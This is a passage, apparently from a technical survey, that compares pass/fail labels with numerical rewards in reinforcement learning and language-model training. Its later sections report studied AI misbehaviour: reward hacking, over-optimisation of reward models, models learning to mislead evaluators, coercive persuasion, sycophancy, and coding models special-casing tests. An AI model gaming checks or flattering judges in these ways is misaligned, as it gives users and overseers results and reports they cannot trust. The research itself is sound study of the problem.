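$$a + (b - a)\,P(\text{pass})$$

so for any $b > a$, the best policy is the one most likely to pass. Squaring the football rewards changed the best tactic, but that requires at least three different rewards.

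The label can come from a person, who can judge almost anything but may also reward flattery, as ChatGPT users did with their thumbs-up ratings in 2025. It can also come from an automatic check, such as a test suite for a computer program. Checks are consistent and take little effort to run, but an agent may learn to pass them without doing the task. Finally, a designer can set a satisfaction level on an existing reward, for instance by accepting any score above 80, but somebody still has to choose the original numbers.

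### What the label discards

Ranking eight responses from best to worst orders all 28 pairs. Pass/fail labels order only the pairs that contain one pass and one fail. That is 12 pairs if two responses pass, 16 if four pass, and none if all eight pass.

Raising the standard recovers part of the ranking by separating good responses from better ones. Suppose four of eight responses pass at first, then two, then one. These three standards settle $16 + 4 + 1 = 21$ pairs and identify the best response. Six of the seven remaining pairs are among the four responses that failed at the start. Those four also fail every higher standard, so raising it never separates a mild failure from a disastrous one.

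### Labels, ratings and comparisons from people

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested how consistently people use labels and ratings. They showed 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers marked each clip good or bad, and the others rated it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

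| Feedback | Same answer the second time | Expected if answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Rating, exactly equal | 25.2% | 9% |
| Rating, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Rating, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that random raters use every answer equally often. By this standard, ratings within two points are at least as consistent as labels. Ratings also took hardly any longer, with both groups spending about 30 minutes on the whole study. But 27 of the 45 raters gave significantly different scores in the second half, compared with 15 of the 45 people who gave labels.

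People also disagreed with each other. On average, a person's pattern of labels differed significantly from those of 58% of the others who gave labels, and a person's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others who gave ratings. So people don't necessarily apply the same standard even when they choose between the same two labels. Yu, Aronson and colleagues also developed a filter that rescales each person's ratings and sorts them into positive and negative. In a robot reaching task, models trained on the filtered ratings did better than models trained on labels or raw ratings. So ratings contain extra information, but an algorithm has to correct for how each person uses the scale.

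There is less direct evidence on how labels compare with pairwise judgements. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six kinds of feedback and finds that they have complementary strengths, but a program generated the feedback. Language-model researchers have compared labels with pairwise judgements on human data, but mostly by taking existing pairs and labelling one response good and the other bad.

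### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a method that trains a language model directly on responses marked desirable or undesirable. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO gives each response the same implied reward as direct preference optimisation (DPO), but without the factor $\beta$:

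$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss for one example is

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence, the average of $r$ over the policy's own responses.

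With $\beta = 0.1$, a desirable response with $r = 20$ has a loss of 0.12 if $z_0 = 0$, but a loss of 0.5 if $z_0$ is also 20. Raising the implied reward of all responses together therefore doesn't reduce the loss. The policy has to raise the reward of desirable responses above its own average.

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require many new samples from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use a biased estimate that takes little compute. They match each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

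The loss changes most quickly when $r = z_0$. When $\beta(r - z_0)$ reaches 5 or −5, the slope is about 38 times smaller, so examples far from the reference point have little effect on training. This helps when a response is mislabelled, but it also weakens the correction when the policy strongly favours a response that really is dangerous. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge more generally that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

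Their experiments suggest that labels lose surprisingly little compared with pairs:

- They split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response and trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. It was significantly better for two of the three Llama models when neither method had supervised training first, and no different for the Pythia models.
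- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With only one response from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0%.
- After discarding 90% of the desirable examples, and giving the remaining ones about 13 times the weight, they still got a better 7-billion-parameter model than with DPO on all the pairs.
- On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-rated conversations, KTO with one response per prompt had a win rate of 63%, against 60% for DPO. The margin of error was nearly four points, so this shows only that the methods are close, although KTO used 72% less data.

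A simpler baseline, which gave +1 to every preferred response and −1 to every rejected one, also matched DPO except on the largest model. DPO may have so little advantage because it too learns from single pairs, which don't show how much better one response is. However, the labels in these tests came from pairs, so "desirable" meant better than one particular alternative. A person who judges responses one at a time may use a different standard.

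Later work also uses KTO where paired data are scarce. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that don't write text strictly from left to right. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO's weights as a way to handle datasets with far fewer desirable than undesirable examples.

### Pass-or-fail checks

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. DeepSeek introduced a popular way to train on such checks, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with its DeepSeekMath model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how it did relative to the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a check that awards $R_i = 1$ to a correct answer and 0 to any other:

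$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A pass then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and a fail has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

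| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation calculated with the number of answers as the divisor, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one fewer, which is also common, would give advantages of +1.62 for a pass and −0.54 for a fail when two of the eight answers pass. When all eight pass or all fail, the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage in these cases is zero.

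The advantages would be the same if a pass earned 100 and a fail −3, because the formula removes the zero point and the unit. It also enlarges small differences. If a numerical reward model scored four answers 0.901 and four 0.899, their advantages would be about +1 and −1, even if the difference was only noise. A pass-or-fail check would give all eight answers an advantage of zero if they were all correct.

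*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because it increases their advantages. Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so rewarding a correct proof also reinforces any pointless detour in it.

Once every answer passes, the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. To improve the policy further, the designer has to raise the standard, for instance by using harder problems or limiting the length of answers.

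### Labels with a named standard

A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with a response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "binary flexible feedback", which ties each label to a stated principle, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no".

They took written comments on about 40,000 prompts, each with two responses, and used a language model to extract principles and the passage that supported each one. They removed principles that a response met only partially, 13.8% of the total, because "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They then kept a principle only if every annotator of the response mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, with 1,414 different principles. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 89% of cases.

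Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a response and a principle. On two benchmarks where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, it beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, always about helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, with varied principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |

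Most of the gain seems to come from naming the principle, since labels about general helpfulness improved the scores by only 1.4 and 2.5 points. In the evaluation, the last model also benefited from a principle chosen to suit each category of question. When the principle was always accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9.

Another version of the reward model reasons before it answers. When Wang and colleagues used it to train the open language model Qwen3-32B, Qwen's score on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score only to 47.5, but that reward model did not reason before scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

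The labels are yes or no, but the reward is not. The policy receives

$$\ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

where the probabilities come from the reward model. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the reward is 0 at 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.99% is therefore worth as much as going from 50% to 99%. A policy trained on this reward keeps trying to satisfy the reward model more completely long after it has met the standard.

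### Test-driven reinforcement learning

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) replaces the reward function with several tests of each trajectory. Pass-or-fail tests define the goal, and the agent succeeds when every trajectory passes all of them. Indicative tests return a number, such as speed, and help the agent improve before it can pass the others.

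The algorithm compares two trajectories as follows:

1. If both pass every test, they are equally good.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, it goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, until it finds one that only one trajectory passes.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, it compares the indicative measurements, starting with the one that has improved least.

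It then fits a numerical return to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, divides the return among the steps, and trains the policy with a standard algorithm. The tests replace the designer's numbers, but the agent still maximises a real-valued reward.

In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to run at a speed of 8, with its torso at least 1.2 high and the cosine of its tilt at least 0.9. The benchmark's reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness and multiplies their combination by a term for speed. An agent trained on that reward stayed upright but too low. The test-driven agent was about as fast and met both posture standards, without anyone choosing weights. Its movements were less steady, probably because the tests apply to whole trajectories. Across several simulated robots, with ten training runs per algorithm, the method matched or beat the benchmark's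 rewards. However, the test functions used the same measurements as those rewards, so an expert had already decided what to measure.

Counting passes can produce seriously wrong rankings when some tests matter more than others. Suppose a treatment has three tests: the patient survives, has no nausea and leaves hospital within a week. A patient who dies quickly without nausea may pass two tests, while a survivor with nausea and a long stay passes one. The second step then ranks the death above the survival. The later steps cannot correct this, because they apply only when the counts are equal.

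The goal also requires every trajectory to pass with certainty, so no policy could meet a survival test in Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation.

### Satisficing regret

Satisficing can also be the objective of learning itself. The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each arm has an unknown average reward. Ordinary regret adds up how far each choice falls short of the best arm. Satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below a satisfaction level $S$:

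$$\sum_t \max\big(0,\; S - \mu_{a_t}\big)$$

where $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm chosen at time $t$. If $S = 0.5$, choosing an arm worth 0.4 costs 0.1, while an arm worth 0.6 costs nothing even if another is worth 0.9. Because the level applies to averages, the sizes of the individual rewards matter again.

*Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2017) showed that several satisficing objectives are equivalent to standard maximising problems. Some of these objectives are easier, though. An earlier version of the paper (2015) reports that regret can stay below a fixed bound if the agent only needs to be sufficiently confident that an arm meets the required level, whereas regret must grow with the logarithm of time if the agent has to find the best arm.

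*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) gives an algorithm, Sat-UCB, that doesn't require knowing in advance whether the level is achievable. The agent chooses among the arms whose average so far meets the level. If there are none, it explores with a standard method that favours arms whose value could still be high. According to Michel's summary of the paper, the algorithm has constant satisficing regret when a good-enough arm exists and ordinary logarithmic regret when none does.

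The constant depends on how far the arms are from the level. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner describe a lower bound that sums $1/(S - \mu_i)$ over all arms below the level. An arm that falls short by 0.1 contributes 10, and one that falls short by 0.01 contributes 100, because recognising it as inadequate takes many more tries. The upper bounds also grow as the best arm approaches the level from above.

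These guarantees are not useful if the arms below the level come arbitrarily close to it. That is common with infinitely many arms, for example when the agent can choose any dose between 0 and 1 and the reward varies smoothly. *Satisficing Exploration in Bandit Optimization* (2024) proposes a general algorithm, SELECT, for such problems.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extend constant satisficing regret from bandits to problems with states. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates a model of the environment and finds the best policy in that model. If the policy's estimated average reward meets the required level, the agent follows it for a while, and otherwise it explores. The agent therefore still solves a maximising problem each time, even though it only needs a good-enough policy.

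The bound holds only if the optimal average reward exceeds the level, and it can be very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, at most 10 expected steps between any two states and an optimum 0.1 above the level, one term is about 126 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound would be uninformative for the first 126 million steps. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think parts of the bound come from their method of proof.

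Their theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so that it can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake can kill a patient. In a bandit, an agent may have constant regret even if it kills a few patients while looking for a good-enough treatment, because those deaths are counted in the constant.

### Aspiration levels

Instead of searching for a policy above a fixed level, an agent can let the level guide every choice. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that values each arm by

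$$\rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the arm's share of past choices and $\bar r_i$ its average reward so far. The agent always takes the arm with the highest value.

Suppose arm A has an average of 0.6 and 80% of past choices, while arm B has an average of 0.8 and 20%. With $S = 0.5$, A is worth 0.08 and B is worth 0.06, so the agent keeps choosing A, the more familiar arm. With $S = 0.95$, both averages fall short of $S$, making A worth −0.28 and B worth −0.03, so the agent switches to B. But as B's share of choices grows, its shortfall is weighted more heavily, and eventually the agent returns to A. If the averages stay the same, the agent ends up choosing A, the worse arm, 30% of the time, because the two values are equal at that share.

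Shinriki and colleagues find the same problem in simulations, where the learner keeps exploring when the level is unattainable. Adjusting the level based on the evidence reduced regret. The rule has a proven bound on its regret when the level is halfway between the values of the best and second-best arms, but setting it there requires knowledge of the arms that the learner is meant to acquire.

Aspiration-based Q-learning aims for an expected return equal to a chosen level, rather than the highest possible return. If two actions are worth 2 and 10 and the aspiration is 5, the agent takes the better one with probability 3/8, because $\tfrac58 \times 2 + \tfrac38 \times 10 = 5$. The method can be unstable when the agent has to learn the values. If the actions are worth 4.9 and 5.1, the agent should choose each half the time, but an error of 0.1 in both estimates can make it always choose the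 same one. This changes the expected returns from earlier states, so their estimates have to adjust too. Ordinary Q-learning can also switch abruptly between actions of similar value, but its value estimates hardly change because they depend on the highest action value.

### Paying for the last fraction of a percent

An agent trained on pass-or-fail rewards keeps trying to become more reliable even when it is already reliable enough. Its expected reward is the probability of a pass, so 99.99% is better than 99.9%. If the label records nothing else, the agent will use any amount of time and electricity to gain that improvement, including by repeatedly checking work that is almost certainly correct.

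With GRPO, training slows down as the pass rate nears 100%. If each answer passes with probability 99.9%, all eight answers in a group pass about 99.2% of the time, and those groups have no effect on training. But in the remaining groups, a lone failure has an advantage of −2.65, so training still pushes the policy towards fewer failures.

The designer could subtract the time or money spent from the reward, but would then have to decide how much of either a pass is worth. Alternatively, the standard could apply to the whole policy instead of each outcome, for example "passes at least 99% of the time". Policies that pass 99.9% and 99.99% of the time then tie, and the agent can choose the one that takes less time or money. Such a standard makes preferences inconsistent, as a 5% limit on crashes does. The agent also has to estimate the pass rate, which takes many trials when the standard is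 close to 100%.

### Why one cut is not enough

A single cut also treats all failures alike. Consider two treatments, and suppose that an outcome passes only if the patient recovers without complications:

| Policy | Good | Mild failure | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 97% | 3% | 0% |

Policy A passes more often, so an agent that maximises the pass rate chooses it, although it kills one patient in a hundred. More labels of the same kind would only make the agent more certain that A is better. Raising the standard would not help either, since deaths and mild failures would still get the same label.

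A second label that records whether the patient survived can separate A from B, because B passes this test every time and A only 99% of the time. If survival has priority, the agent chooses B and uses the original label only to break ties. The two labels sort outcomes into three classes, and nobody has to say how many mild failures are as bad as a death.

To give survival real priority, the algorithm has to keep the labels separate, for instance by filtering on survival first, as in lexicographic Q-learning. If the labels are added together instead, so that a good outcome scores 2, a mild failure 1 and a death 0, both policies average exactly 1.97. A third label that only survivors can pass would break this tie in favour of B, but the sum would then unintentionally set a finite penalty for death.

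The more important label often provides less information. Under policy A, about 92% of groups of eight patients contain no death, so with GRPO the survival label would have no effect in those groups. If the risk were one in a million, only about 8 groups in a million would contain a death. A designer who doesn't want strict priority to apply to such small risks can instead set a limit, such as at most one death in 100,000, and let the agent maximise good outcomes within it. The limit is a number, but a doctor or a patient can discuss it directly.

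## What happens to reward hacking and misspecified goals

Training on a real-valued reward can fail in four ways:

- The designer weighs two aims wrongly, for example with a penalty for death that enough comfort can outweigh.
- The reward is only a proxy for the goal, and the two diverge when the agent optimises hard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.
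- The agent influences the judge or the scoring process. In another of their examples, a robot whose task was to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model.
- The data leave the goal undetermined, so several rewards fit the same evidence but lead to different behaviour.

Strict ranking can remove wrong trade-offs, but the other three failures can still occur with ranked rewards, comparisons and good-enough labels, because a signal can favour the wrong behaviour without using real numbers.

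### Trade-offs and the case against scalar rewards

Ranking survival above comfort removes the need for an exchange rate between them, although the designer may not want strict priority. Methods based on comparisons can still give outcomes the wrong weight. The Bradley-Terry model can count an extra minute of waiting as much as a death, and a win rate gives a rare death no more weight than an equally rare headache. A single pass/fail threshold puts deaths and mild complications in the same class.

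Trade-offs are also central to the debate about *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver and colleagues treat a single number as a sufficient reward signal. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that intelligent behaviour often involves several objectives, and that a scalar reward is too risky a basis for a general intelligence that shares human values. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, their safety argument is that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. For instance, if a reward adds profit and safety together, enough profit outweighs any finite harm. An agent that keeps the two separate can also adapt when the designer's priorities change.

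The usual reply is that one can always turn a vector into a single number. The agent has to choose one policy, and if its choices satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some real-valued utility leads to the same choices.

Suppose three treatments score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for tumour control and comfort. No weighted sum selects the balanced treatment, because if the two weights add up to 1, it always gets 4 while one of the others gets at least 5. But a designer who wants balance can score each treatment by its smaller entry, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This score is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but leaves open the possibility of a better scalar reward. However, the smaller of two totals is not a sum of separate rewards for each step, so the agent would have to remember both totals as it goes along.

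The reply fails for strict priority, which violates continuity, so no real-valued utility can represent it. It also assumes that somebody already knows how to combine the entries, but wrong trade-offs mostly arise because nobody does. Keeping the entries separate lets the designer postpone deciding how to combine them until there are actual policies to compare.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues define when a proxy can lead an agent astray. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

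$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. A tie under either reward does not count.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans, and we assume for now that it never randomises its choices.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
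|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

So leaving out a room or ignoring small differences is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when without knowing the true rewards.

The harmless cases disappear once the robot can randomise. In the first row, the proxy ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

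Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same holds if the agent may use only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. Other unhackable proxies can exist if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this finite-set result, which fails when the policies' visit counts, the discounted numbers of times they take each action in each state, all lie on one line.

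The same paper applies the definition to an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Even with the correct reward, the model can mispredict the consequences of two policies and rank the worse one higher, so the agent may perform well only in simulation. Here a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a useful unexploitable model exists.

The definition of hackability uses numbers only to rank policies. One can replace $J_1$ with the designer's preferences and $J_2$ with any other way of ranking policies, such as a win rate, a pass rate or a lexicographic order. Any of these can rank the worse of two policies higher, so reward hacking does not require real-valued rewards.

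Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is technically hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that behaviour. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the trained policy and a reference policy. The proxy is then unhackable unless it and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the comparison that matters most to a developer deciding whether to replace one policy with the other.

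### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward models learned from comparisons are proxies too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model harder against one. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of them. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies, using best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

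The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers it to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

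Random errors in the proxy do not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected gold score by half a point, so the expected gold score never declines. A decline requires another kind of error, such as those that arise when the policy finds responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

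Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

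Because best-of-$n$ selection uses only the order of the proxy's scores, these experiments also apply to methods that discard the sizes of rewards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the limit depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy may have a KL divergence of at most $K$. The average gain is then at most

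$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger $K$ no longer raises the bound and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. With $p = 1$ and a large enough $K$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by just 37%.

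Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns from extra comparisons clearly diminished rapidly. The theory covers average gains with normally distributed rewards, not rare disasters far below the average. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a model instead of people as the judge.

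### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and SLiC at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

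As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, as its bounded objective would suggest, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately.

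Correcting for summary length did not solve the problem of over-optimisation, and neither did fitting the comparisons more closely. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no clear relationship with the win rate. A developer therefore can't detect over-optimisation from the training data alone and needs new judgements of the model's current responses.

### Persuading the judge

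Fresh human judgements help only if people can recognise a good response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot comparisons and the other on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

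Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems from before and after training. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
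| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed. According to the evaluators, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its programs were harder to read.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious errors in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such examples can still learn to be convincing, even if it cannot learn to be right. They repeated the experiment with general comparisons, using a newer model and a more realistic set-up, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they also fixed the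 bugs, training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. They did not repeat the other two experiments, but report that the code also truncated about 35% of the programming prompts.

The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on human approval. They may still indicate what happens when a model lacks the information it needs to answer correctly but has to satisfy a judge. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

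*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) found that training a model to persuade, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, led it to distort facts and coerce its audience. This training could also make the model worse at recognising fabricated claims. Instructions to use honest strategies, or honest demonstrations before training, helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations still behaved better than models without them after the same amount of training.

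*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much conversations with a model changed people's attitudes. Supervised training on persuasive examples increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, but adding IPO, which trains on comparisons, brought no further increase. So training on comparisons does not automatically make a model more persuasive. The study was not preregistered, and IPO limits how far a model moves from its starting point, so other methods may have a larger effect.

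There is better evidence that comparisons can reward flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Optimising for these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Nash learning and self-play avoid a numerical score for each response, but they rely on the same judges, so a preference for flattery affects them too.

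### Thumbs-up ratings and test suites

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic evaluations and tests with users looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

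A thumbs-up labels a response as good enough, but the judge who gives it may like being flattered. If OpenAI had ranked these labels strictly below its main signal, the labels could not have weakened that signal. They would also have had almost no influence, because they would have mattered only in ties, and two responses rarely get exactly the same score on a numerical signal.

Flattery doesn't work on automatic tests, but a coding model can pass them without solving the problem, for example by detecting the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks but in only 0.7% on a larger set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

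*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, makes cheating easier to measure by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by breaking those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software problems. Honest success is impossible on these tasks, so the result does not show how often the model cheats on ordinary ones.

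Cheating also makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the tasks on which the model cheated. Similarly, in METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, depends on how the evaluator scores cheating.

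More thorough tests block some shortcuts, and hiding the scoring code makes others harder to find. But the label still records only whether the program passed, so every shortcut the tests miss gets the same reward as a genuine solution.

### An error in the first priority

Strict ranking prevents lower priorities from outweighing the first one, even when the first one is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to minimise deaths, then maximise comfort, but its signal counts only deaths on the premises. One policy treats patients to the end, and another discharges dying patients early:

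| Policy | Recorded deaths | Actual deaths | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat to the end | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5 |
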